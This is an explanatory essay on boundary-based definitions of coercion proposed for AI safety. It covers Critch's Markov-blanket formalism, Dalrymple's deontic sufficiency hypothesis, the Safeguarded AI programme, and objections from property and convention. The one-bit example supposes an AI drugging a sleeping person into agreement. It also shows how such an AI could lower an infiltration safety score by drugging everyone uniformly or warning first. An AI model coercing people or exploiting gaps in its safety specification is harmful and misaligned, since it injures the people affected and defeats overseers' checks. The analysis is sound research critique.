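# Boundary-based tests of coercion for AI, and where they give no clear answer

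## What a boundary test of coercion is, and why it was proposed for AI

Under a boundary test of coercion, an action is coercive if and only if it crosses another agent's boundary without permission, or threatens to. An agent can be a person, an organisation, an animal or an AI system. Its boundary (some writers prefer "membrane") is whatever separates it from its surroundings and ought to be under its own control, such as skin, a fence, a firewall or the senses. Since 2022 a handful of AI safety researchers have proposed respect for boundaries as a way to state what a powerful AI must not do to people.

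Suppose an AI system injects someone with a drug against their will. Under the test, this is coercion because the needle pierces the person's skin without their consent, and few people would dispute that result. Now suppose an AI system buys the only water supply in a dry region, at a fair price, from a willing seller. The system touches nobody and takes nothing that belonged to the people who drink the water, so it crosses no boundary and, under the test, coerces no one. But the system now sets the terms on which those people get water, and if it asks for their labour in return, they have little choice but to agree.

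### Coercion and the rule against starting force

In its narrow sense, coercion means using force or threats to get people to do something or refrain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that people also use the word more loosely, for peer pressure or the pull of advertising. Most philosophers have kept to the narrow sense, and from Aquinas to the middle of the twentieth century they tied coercion to violence and the threat of violence. Robert Nozick changed the emphasis in 1969. On his account, P coerces Q only if P credibly tells Q that some act will bring a consequence that makes the act less attractive than refraining, and Q refrains partly for that reason. The injection does not meet those conditions, because the AI demanded nothing. The boundary test is therefore closer to the older tradition, since it deals mainly with force and covers threats in a second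 clause.

In political philosophy, the boundary test is closest to the non-aggression principle, the libertarian rule that nobody may initiate force, or threaten to, against other people or their property. John Locke wrote in 1689 that no one ought to harm another in "life, health, liberty, or possessions". Murray Rothbard, in a 1963 essay, made non-aggression the rule from which the rest of libertarian theory follows, and permitted violence only in defence against an aggressor. A householder may therefore push a burglar out of the door, because the householder did not initiate the force. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described a person's rights as a boundary and asked whether others might cross it if they paid compensation. Some of the difficulties with boundary tests were already present in this earlier work. Locke, for example, allowed people to claim land and other natural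 resources only if they left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition that bears on the water supply.

### The proposals for AI

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, came to boundaries from game theory. His *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022) starts from an idea he thinks is missing from the foundations of game theory and works towards AI alignment and the risk of human extinction. The gap shows up in standard theories of how two parties will split a gain, which need a disagreement point (what each party gets if the negotiation fails) and treat it as fixed. John Nash pointed out in 1953 that it often isn't. If one side makes a violent threat during the talks, the other may call the police, and the first side's fallback becomes jail. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from the negotiation, and for many people that protection is a home they can return to.

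Preferences alone don't define a natural zero, a level at which the agent has simply been left alone. A utility function, the usual mathematical summary of an agent's preferences, represents the same preferences after any change of scale from *x* to *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, so its zero is arbitrary. Critch suggests that existing boundaries supply the missing zero, which is why he wants to treat them "as more fundamental than preferences, rather than as merely a feature of them". He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions, in physical space or in something like cyberspace. His examples range from a cell membrane to a national border, but he does not count an arbitrary constraint or social norm as a boundary.

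Chris Lakin, who collected much of this work in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), turned it into a proposal about safety. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin observes that a bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, and that a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. He suggests that much of an agent's safety may consist in keeping its membrane intact, which he calls bare minimum safety. An intact membrane does not bring anyone good fortune, and he doubts that an unpierced membrane is all that "safety" ought to mean.

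Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute works in computer security on the object-capability model, a way of building software in which a process can read or change a resource only if it holds the permission to do so. Cryptography can enforce such permissions. Lakin's compilation applies the idea to people: the things that only you can observe resemble read permissions, and the things that only you can control resemble write permissions. As Lakin understands him, Miller thinks the danger from AI comes mostly from gross imbalances of power rather than from artificial intelligence as such. Miller's remedy is good security, which does not depend on the good intentions of outsiders.

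The most ambitious use of boundaries belongs to David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sketched a plan in which an AI's proposals would have to pass a check against a mathematical model of the world before anyone acted on them. The plan needs a list of things to check for. Dalrymple conjectured that a short and understandable list would do, and called the conjecture the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties). It has two parts:

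- There is a set of features, each a number computed from a possible course of events over a finite time, that humans can understand and that makes existential safety highly probable if every feature stays near zero.
- Technology within scientific reach can, with high probability, hold all of them at zero.

Zero here means that the bad thing did not happen. For example, one feature might measure how far anything has forced its way through a person's skin. Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) draws the practical conclusion that it may be possible to prevent actively harmful outcomes first and work out how to get everything we want later.

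Boundaries are Dalrymple's leading candidate for the features, but they are not part of the hypothesis itself, which could be true with some other list even if boundaries fail. He was optimistic largely because Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had made progress in formalising boundaries. Whether the hypothesis survives the objections is also a separate question from whether the test correctly defines coercion. The list would cover little. According to a 2023 explanation of the plan, which Lakin reproduces, it could help stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary.

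Dalrymple also argued, in a February 2023 post that appears in Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), that a world with powerful and alien AIs needs a "night watchman" able to threaten force, whose only job might be to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. He has acknowledged that the phrase comes from Nozick, whose minimal state does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. In Lakin and Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He agreed that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that clean air and clean water would probably need their own specifications.

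### Dalrymple's programme in 2026

The plan became Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the British public research funder ARIA, and Dalrymple was its first director. The programme has since moved far from boundaries. In November 2025 Dalrymple dropped the strand that would have funded specialised machine-learning research. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical advisor.

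In May 2026 Ammann published a programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves £18m from that strand into tools for mathematical modelling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new security projects worth £22m. Ammann's example of a safety specification is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The thesis contains no specification in terms of agents' boundaries. It does include research on how to elicit and combine the preferences of the people a system affects, which is work that using boundaries was meant to avoid.

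Dalrymple's own reasons for moving on are mostly political. The original plan assumed that governments would agree to make everyone with enough computing power use AI by a safe method. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an interview from July, he says he no longer thinks this is feasible. He now puts more hope in the AI systems themselves. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that the leading language models grasped what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of this is an argument against boundaries, and if anything the underlying idea has survived the change of plan. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), he expects independent minds to discover and broadly accept principles that value non-coercion,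 a prediction that still needs an account of what coercion is.

### The case for the test

The best argument for a boundary test is that one needs to know little to apply it. An AI that tries to satisfy human preferences must find out what billions of people want, decide what to do when they disagree, and account for how its own actions can change what they want. An AI that keeps out of people's bodies and minds can skip most of this. In Lakin's example of a bacterium, one can leave the membrane alone without having any view about what the bacterium wants. Critch adds that outsiders can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information two regions share, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour.

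The test is also a prohibition, and an agent can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by holding back. Duties to help, by contrast, compete for the agent's time and resources and force it to rank one person's needs against another's. The case for the test is strongest when it constrains only the AI's own actions, because this advantage shrinks if the AI must also defend boundaries, as the night watchman would. When a commenter on the compilation raised the example of killing Hitler in 1940, Lakin wondered whether the theory would need a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations", and disliked how close that came to utilitarianism.

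A boundary test also requires very little agreement. Neighbours with opposite views on religion and politics can live side by side as long as they agree where the fence runs. If AI systems turn out to have aims that humans do not share, humans and AI systems may still be able to agree on boundaries. In January 2023 Dalrymple called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his favourite target for AI, and described it as "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values.

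### The steps of the test

These proposals use three kinds of boundaries. Bodily boundaries, such as skin, enclose an organism. Property boundaries enclose things and places under someone's control, such as a yard or a computer network. Informational boundaries surround a mind or a data store and limit what information gets in or out. The non-aggression principle covers bodies and property. The AI proposals emphasize information far more, because a capable AI may be able to affect people more by what it shows them than by touching them.

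For any of these, applying the test takes five steps.

1. **Locate the boundary.** Someone has to settle what lies inside the agent and what lies outside. With a needle and an arm this is easy. Dalrymple's boundaries, however, are divisions in a causal model of the world and need not match any surface in space.

2. **Detect a crossing.** A crossing is any effect that passes the boundary, and a violation is a crossing that the rule forbids. In the comments on Lakin's membranes post, Dalrymple judged that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, since it arrives through the senses in the usual way. A sound that damages the listener does.

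3. **Judge its size.** Everyone's breath, noise and reflected light reach other people all day long. Without a de minimis threshold, a size below which a crossing counts as nothing, the rule would forbid living near anybody.

4. **Check permission.** A surgeon cuts into a patient who has agreed to it. Dalrymple uses this case to show that a boundary-protecting AI with no grasp of consent would stop the scalpel. He credits Critch with a wider idea of "boundary protocols", under which agents could open their boundaries by agreement, but in 2024 he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

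5. **Compare with a baseline.** The baseline is the situation against which one measures the act's effect, for example what would have happened anyway or what the person is owed. Dalrymple takes the counterfactual reading. Withholding a cure from a dying stranger is then no violation, because an omission adds nothing to what would have happened. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably is one, although more concrete around somebody who already cannot get out would not be.

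The injection gives the same answer at every step. The water purchase drops out at the second, and consent and baselines never come up.

### Three ways to fail

A boundary test can fail by giving the wrong answer or by giving no settled answer (indeterminacy). Indeterminacy has two sources.

One is vagueness. Evan Miyazono, commenting on the 2024 dialogue, asked how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it becomes a violation, and gave as examples the carbon dioxide in his own breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. The extremes are clear, but no particular dose between them seems to be where violation begins.

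The other is multiplicity, where several lines are equally defensible. Miyazono's examples are property rights and the sovereignty of municipalities, whose boundaries vary widely with local law and custom. Each line may be perfectly sharp, but closer measurement can't determine which one to use.

Under-inclusion is a different fault, in which the test gives a clear result of "no crossing" for an act that seems coercive or gravely harmful, as with the water supply. A commenter on Lakin's post raised a harsher case by asking Dalrymple about destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the person. Dalrymple answered that this is "almost surely not" a piercing, and concluded that an AI would need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food, in addition to the prohibitions. Lakin suggested that a membrane extended to include property rights could deal with the case,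 but the commenter replied that the food sources people depend on usually belong to a farmer rather than to them. The inhabitants of the dry region are in the same position because they never owned the water.

A defender can still say that the purchase is dangerous but not coercive, and that some other rule should cover it. Dalrymple and Lakin can say this because neither claims that boundaries cover all of safety. The reply is harder for anyone who defends the "if and only if", because they must explain why "work for me or go thirsty" is not coercion when the speaker owns the well.

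## Defining a boundary mathematically

The first two steps of the test are locating a boundary and detecting a crossing. The non-aggression principle mostly leaves both to common sense and the courts, but an AI system needs more explicit instructions. Critch and Dalrymple have each tried to provide them. Critch's version, set out in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), is the more detailed.

### Critch's four-way split

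Critch models the world as a sequence of complete states, each depending only on the previous one and on chance. In this model, a living system is a way of dividing the world's state into four parts.

- The viscera, V, are the inside of the system. In a person they would include the organs and the thoughts.
- The active boundary, A, consists of the features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls. An observer would call them actions.
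- The passive boundary, P, consists of the features that the surroundings mainly control, which amount to perceptions.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

The parts must cover the whole world without overlapping, but they need not be regions of space. A and P form a boundary because V and E affect each other only through them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a 2023 plain-language account of the construction, gives the example of light, which acts on the eyes before the eyes act on the brain.

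Statisticians call this kind of go-between a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. No real boundary separates the two perfectly; for example, viruses get into the body, and faint electrical traces of brain activity get out. Critch therefore calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and measures how much it leaks.

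He measures the leak with mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows some third thing. Critch defines infiltration, the inward leak, as

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

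where I stands for conditional mutual information, Agg combines all the moments into a single number (an average, say, or a maximum) and φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. Imagine an observer who knows everything about a person's inside, actions and perceptions at this moment, and who wants to predict the person's inside and actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much it would help this observer to learn the state of the environment as well. If it would not help at all, then whatever the environment did to the person, it did through their perceptions.

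Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction:

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Exfiltration is how much a person's inside reveals about what happens next outside, beyond what their actions already reveal. Mind-reading would be an example, so this half of the construction concerns privacy. A test of coercion mostly needs the other half, infiltration.

The last part of Critch's definition explains why infiltration might matter morally. It also requires a living system to make decisions that tend to keep the whole arrangement going. Critch represents these decisions by a rule that takes V, A and P as inputs, but not the environment, and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe a person perfectly only if infiltration is zero, so infiltration is roughly the extent to which the world determines what people think and do without going through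 their own decisions.

This also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The 2023 account defines a boundary violation simply as infiltration, so the surgeon's cut would seem to count as a violation even when the patient has agreed to it.

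Garrabrant, commenting on the post, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions. Some features may be under the control of both sides, and others under the control of neither. The position of your hand during a handshake seems to be under shared control. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant thought the idea interesting but found the forced division "a little too approximate to my taste".

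### A one-bit example

This example uses Critch's formula but is not his. An AI system has a request for someone who is asleep. It tosses a fair coin. On heads it injects the person with a drug that will make them agree to anything, and on tails it does nothing. E is the result of the toss, and V is whether the person is ready to agree a moment later. Nothing reaches the person's senses, so P contains no information about the toss.

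An observer who knows only V, A and P at the time of the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the person's state of mind will be. Learning how the coin fell removes all of it, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the drug is less reliable, so that the person's state matches the coin only 90% of the time whichever way it falls, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and infiltration is about 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the person is awake, and on heads the AI shows them a message so persuasive that they always agree. The coin influences them as much as it did in the first case, but now through P. Anyone who knows what the person saw can predict what they will do, and learning how the coin landed doesn't improve the prediction. Infiltration is therefore 0, however persuasive or dishonest the message is.

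| What the AI does | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Drugs the sleeper on heads; the drug always works | 1 bit |
| The same, but the outcome matches the coin 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Shows an irresistible message on heads | 0 |
| Drugs the person on heads, and they see the needle coming | 0 |
| Drugs the sleeper with probability 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| Drugs the sleeper with probability 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
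| Always drugs the sleeper | 0 |
| Never drugs the sleeper | 0 |

The bottom half of the table shows a problem with using infiltration as a safety measure, because an AI that always drugs people gets the same score as one that never does. Mutual information measures how far variation in one thing goes along with variation in another, and if the injection is certain, there is no variation to measure. The observer can predict the drugged state from the AI's known habits, without any information about the environment. At a probability of 0.99, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain.

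The formula also fails when the person sees the needle coming, for a related reason. The observer can tell from the sight of the needle how the coin fell, so learning the result directly adds nothing, even though the drug changed the person's mind and the sight of the needle did not. Read literally, the formula would let an AI lower its score by giving a visible warning first.

Critch could answer that infiltration would rarely be exactly zero in the real world, because his E contains the whole environment, including the size of the dose and the exact time of the injection, and the person's state will vary a little with all of it. But the score would reflect how much the injections differ from one another, and an AI could still lower it by drugging everybody in exactly the same way.

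### Which histories to count

The problem comes from φ, the distribution over histories. The same needle and drug gave 1 bit, 0.08 bits or 0 bits, depending only on how often the AI uses them under φ.

The choice of φ affects where the boundary lies as well as how much leaks through it. One critic of the definition made this point in 2024 with Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns keep their shape as they glide about. Intuitively, a glider has a boundary because it would stay intact even if, say, something shot at it. But if φ contains only histories in which a single glider crosses an empty world, so little happens that many other ways of dividing the world would probably score just as well as the glider's outline. Including bullets, scarce food and other patterns in φ rules out these accidental boundaries, but somebody still has to decide which hazards to include and how likely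 they are.

There may be one true distribution for the physical world, on which well-informed observers would converge, as the critic allowed. That would resolve the Lenia case but not the sleeper case, because the true distribution includes the AI's own behaviour. If the AI in fact drugs people every night, infiltration is zero under the true φ.

This weakens the argument that very different agents could agree on boundaries more easily than on preferences. If two observers with different expectations about the world can measure different amounts of infiltration in the same act, they must first agree on more than the formula suggests. Critch labels the argument as speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem to prove.

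### Testing by intervention

The critic's remedy was to start from a causal model of the world's stable mechanisms and find boundaries by asking what would happen if one changed something. The critic had in mind the method in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

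Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If an experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse starts going left. By changing each mechanism in turn and seeing which other mechanisms respond, they can work out which variable is a decision and which is the goal it serves. They prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram under suitable assumptions.

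For the sleeper, an experimenter would hold fixed everything the person perceives, switch the injection on and off, and see whether the person's state of mind changes. It does, no matter how often the AI gives injections on its own. Whether the person sees the needle doesn't matter either, because the experimenter can vary the drug while keeping the sight of the needle the same. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a short commentary, draws the same distinction between inferring from observation and inferring from intervention. It argues that an agent needs a causal picture of its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions.

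An intervention can show that something, such as a drug, can affect a person without going through their senses, but not that anyone has used it on them. Nearly everyone would respond to the drug, so the experiment gives the same result for a person the AI drugs every night and for one it has never approached. Finding a violation requires comparing what the AI did with something else it might have done.

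The method is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes that someone can measure and set every variable in the model. That is easy in a simulation, but an AI that used such experiments to find human boundaries would have to cross quite a few of them.

The method also leaves open how much of the world belongs to the agent. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so on this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, but it also means that the agent's boundary depends on the question being asked.

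### Dalrymple's definition

In the comments on Lakin's membranes post, Dalrymple gave a definition that includes the missing comparison. It uses three models of the same events. The first is a detailed physical model of the world. The second is an abstract causal model of the person, in which the surroundings affect the inside only through the usual channels. The third has the same variables as the second but may include any causal links across the boundary that improve its predictions. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the second model's predictions worse, relative to the third's, than they would have been without the act.

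Suppose the abstract model gives an undisturbed sleeper a 5% chance of waking up ready to agree to anything. The AI injects the drug, and the person agrees. Dalrymple did not specify how to measure prediction error, but one way is by surprise. An outcome with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 4.3 bits. A model with a direct link from the drug to the mind would have given the outcome a probability close to 1, so its surprise is close to zero. Without the injection, the two models would have predicted equally well. The injection therefore creates a gap of about 4.3 bits between their prediction errors, whether the AI injects people every night or decides by coin toss.

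So the definition repairs the worst fault in infiltration, as long as the abstract model stays the same. If someone fitted the model to a population that an AI drugs every night, it would predict agreement, and the gap would disappear. Dalrymple presumably means a model of people as they are now, because he repeatedly appeals to what is "typical" of humans. That choice seems sensible, but the model would need revising as people and their surroundings change. Somebody would then have to decide which changes are ordinary history and which result from earlier violations.

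The modeller also has to decide which abilities the model includes. Dalrymple counts the concrete around the house as a probable piercing because the ordinary model of a person includes being able to walk to nearby streets, and the concrete makes that model wrong. He does not count destroying all of someone's food sources, but the ordinary model might equally include being able to get a meal, and destroying the food sources would then make it wrong in much the same way. The definition doesn't settle which abilities to include, so two modellers could both follow it, disagree about the food, and find no measurement that would decide between them.

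### Boundaries that move

Even when people agree on a model, a Markov blanket may not be able to follow an agent that moves around. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, at first thought it could not. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an early version of his argument, and he published a fuller one in November 2023, crediting it to his colleague Sam Eisenstat.

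The argument begins with a network whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time. A Markov blanket is a particular set of those variables, which works for someone who sits still or moves along a path known in advance, but not for a woman who turns left or right at a junction depending on what she sees. A blanket wide enough to enclose both paths also encloses a lot of empty street, while a blanket around one path misses her whenever she takes the other. Almost anything worth calling an agent reacts to its surroundings in this way. One could instead build the network with a variable that stands for the woman wherever she is, but then the model already identifies the agent, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

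John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this was true only of what he called structural blankets, made by cutting a given network in two. In general, a Markov blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside independent of the outside, and these can travel with the agent. The temperature of a person's skin is a valid variable even though the skin moves. Demski accepted the point and added a note to the post saying that he had made an unnecessary assumption.

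His retraction came with the reservation that if the blanket no longer lines up with the underlying causal network, it does not automatically inherit the network's arrows. Without arrows, it is hard to say which parts of the boundary are perceptions and which are actions, a distinction Critch's definition needs. Another participant in the discussion suggested building a higher-level causal model and matching every intervention on the physical model to an intervention on the higher-level one. That might well work, but someone would still have to choose the higher-level model.

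*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm for finding moving blankets. It uses observations of many small elements to label each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, which allows for objects that travel or exchange matter with their surroundings. In a burning fuse, for example, the boundary is the point between the burnt and unburnt parts, and it moves along the fuse while the material stays put. In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle and a simulated cell.

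Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a blanket proves little by itself. Every element has one at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows extremely fast with the system's size. A blanket, they write, "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". Picking out the blankets that correspond to things we would recognise takes an additional principle. They use Occam's razor, choosing the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

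*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a smaller project by Gunnar Zarncke, aims to detect agents directly. It describes a program that takes unlabelled data from a simulation, groups variables that share information, and checks whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak of ε bits. If the check fails, the program repeats the process with fewer groups. Zarncke tested it on simulated agents that were little more than simple controllers. When agents shared resources or interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. It also counted several solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way.

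Zarncke found these results reasonable on reflection, and they may be reasonable for describing a system. But merging would be awkward in a rule against coercion, because people who interact a great deal are often the ones who need protection from each other. If a violent husband and his wife count as one agent, his violence crosses no boundary. A larger ε might keep them as separate agents, but the data don't determine how large it should be.

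Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, for how nearly independent the inside and the outside are, given a local blanket. This probably describes nature more accurately than a sharp line does. But it also makes the vagueness of boundaries part of the mathematics, and a rule that has to permit or forbid an act will eventually need a cut-off.

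### Are blankets in the world or in the model?

Markov blankets were a modest statistical tool until the neuroscientist Karl Friston used them in his free energy principle. According to this theory, living things persist by minimising a quantity related to how surprising their sensations are, and each has a Markov blanket between itself and its surroundings. Critch independently reached a nearly identical diagram. He rejects the claim that organisms minimise surprise but, like Friston, he uses a Markov blanket to mark the edge of a living system.

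The main criticism of that idea comes from Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, and statisticians can use it to identify which variables are safe to ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that Friston blankets require further assumptions. In their view, most of the justification for a physical boundary comes from those assumptions.

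They illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If the brain's command is treated as the inside, the standard recipe for its blanket includes the command's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. The hammer is another cause of the neurons' firing, so it is part of the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are treated as the inside instead, the blanket still includes the hammer, along with anything else that could move the leg, such as someone kicking it. An AI that relied on this recipe would therefore count a weapon used against someone as part of that person's boundary.

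The example is less of a problem for Critch than for Friston, because Critch doesn't derive the four parts from the recipe. He assumes a division into V, A, P and E and then measures how well it holds. But he still faces the other half of the criticism, that a blanket can be found only after someone has chosen what to count as inside. Friston's best-known simulation shows how much can depend on that choice. Particles drift in a kind of primordial soup, and a blanket appears around a cluster of them, rather like a cell membrane. To get this result, Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. He counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although the particles also exerted ordinary mechanical forces on each other. Bruineberg and colleagues could find no justification for leaving those forces out.

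Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) have since argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the same holds for agents in general. They maintain that one can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame, which includes a decision about where its boundary lies. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be an object in their hand or part of how they feel their way around, depending on what they are doing. On this view, nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

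*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper proposes to recover objectivity by sorting systems into three classes according to how they process information, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. This may help to decide whether something is an agent, but it is less clear that it helps to decide where the agent stops, because Bohr's walker belongs to the same class with or without the stick.

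A more relaxed reply is that we should not expect a theory of agents to give each agent a single boundary, and that it does not need to. One published response to Bruineberg and colleagues makes this argument and adds that the extra assumptions needed to pick a boundary are not necessarily arbitrary. The philosopher Andy Clark had already argued that an organism often has several blankets at once and that they change over time. He welcomed this result because he thinks that minds extend into tools and surroundings. Biologists treat cells as real even though they draw the boundary around a cell for one purpose and around the whole animal for another.

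This seems right as a defence of the science, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to forbid boundary crossings. A biologist can use both boundaries, whereas an AI deciding whether it may take the stick needs to know which one applies. In many cases the choice makes no difference. Every plausible boundary around a person encloses their bloodstream, for example, so any of them would rule out needles. Where the boundaries differ, an AI could stay out of everything that any of them encloses, but it would then have to leave alone every stick that anyone might be using to feel their way. If it stayed out only of what all of them enclose, it could take a blind man's cane out of his hand without touching his fingers, because some plausible boundaries stop at his skin.

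## Boundaries that depend on convention: property, groups and computer systems

Taking the blind man's cane is legally theft because he owns it, whether or not it counts as part of his body or mind. A defender of the boundary test can likewise use ownership to draw the boundary, and for land, bank accounts and computer networks this is almost the only way to draw one. But the boundary then depends on rules that people made and could have made differently.

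Someone who walks across a farmer's empty pasture in Scotland usually does nothing wrong, because a 2003 law gives everyone a right of responsible access to most land. The same walk in England is usually a trespass unless it follows a public path. Oil under a ranch in Texas generally belongs to a private owner, while in most other countries underground oil belongs to the state. Measuring how the walker, the farmer and the field affect each other would not reveal these differences.

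In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Miyazono used property as an example of a boundary that somebody has to choose. He saw an advantage in this, because people who build AI systems could adopt the boundaries that local law already protects, without having to change the law or enforce only the part of it that a theory can derive. He also guessed that boundaries nobody has to choose, such as the edge of a human body, might be enough for preserving life.

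His own examples make that guess look optimistic. He asked when a fetus gets its own boundary. A causal model can treat a pregnant woman and the fetus as one system or as two. People who disagree about abortion mostly agree about the physiology but differ on the moral importance of each boundary, so more data about the placenta won't resolve their disagreement.

Miyazono also asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Suppose a dying woman asks her doctor for a lethal injection. The doctor violates the boundary if it protects her metabolism, but not if it protects her control over her own body, because she asked for the injection. The physical boundary is the same in both cases, so even with bodies, someone has to decide what the boundary is for.

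### Families, friendships and companies

Dalrymple agreed in the same dialogue that boundaries might extend to nations, institutions and "other things". A nation has a border, but it is less obvious what boundary a family, a friendship or a company with no office has beyond the bodies of its members.

The company is the easiest of these cases to fit to the mathematical definitions. Its staff may live in ten countries, but they exchange thousands of messages with each other and deal with outsiders through a few channels, such as a sales address and a website. In Critch's terms, one could treat the internal messages as the inside and the channels as the boundary, and the leak might be fairly small. An intruder who reads the internal messages would then cross the company's boundary without going near anyone's body.

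Suppose a rival hires half of a company's staff by offering better pay. Every employee leaves willingly, so the rival crosses no individual's boundary, yet the company may not survive. Whether this violates the company's boundary depends on its contracts and where it operates. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an English court held that a theatre manager could sue a competitor for persuading an opera singer to break an exclusive contract. California, by contrast, has refused since 1872 to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

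A friendship has no contracts or passwords. Someone can end one by truthfully telling each friend what the other said in private, and both friends hear the words as they would in any conversation. Few legal systems would offer them a remedy. North Carolina, however, still allows a husband or wife to sue a third person for luring away a spouse's affections, which amounts to a legal boundary around a marriage. Most American states have abolished such claims, and in doing so they seem to have removed a boundary rather than discovered that none existed.

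A group's boundary can also conflict with those of its members. When police enter a house to stop a man beating his son, they cross the family's boundary to protect the boy's. A government that forbids its citizens to leave may say it is defending the nation's border. An AI that had to respect both the group's boundary and its members' would need to rank them, which would take a moral judgement that the boundaries themselves don't provide.

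One could avoid this by giving groups only the boundaries that their members agree to. This works reasonably well for companies and friendships but badly for families and nations, because children do not choose their parents and most people become citizens at birth.

### The circularity objection

If coercion means crossing a property line without permission, and property lines are whatever the law enforces, then nobody can tell whether an act is coercive until they know who rightfully owns what, which is often the question in dispute.

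Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, gave the classic version of this objection in 1923, in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver favoured a government that mostly left the market alone, and thought it would involve little coercion. Hale replied that such a government would constantly use force on behalf of owners. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids a man who owns nothing to eat any food without its owner's permission, and the police would stop him if he took it. He therefore needs money, and to get it he has to do what some employer wants.

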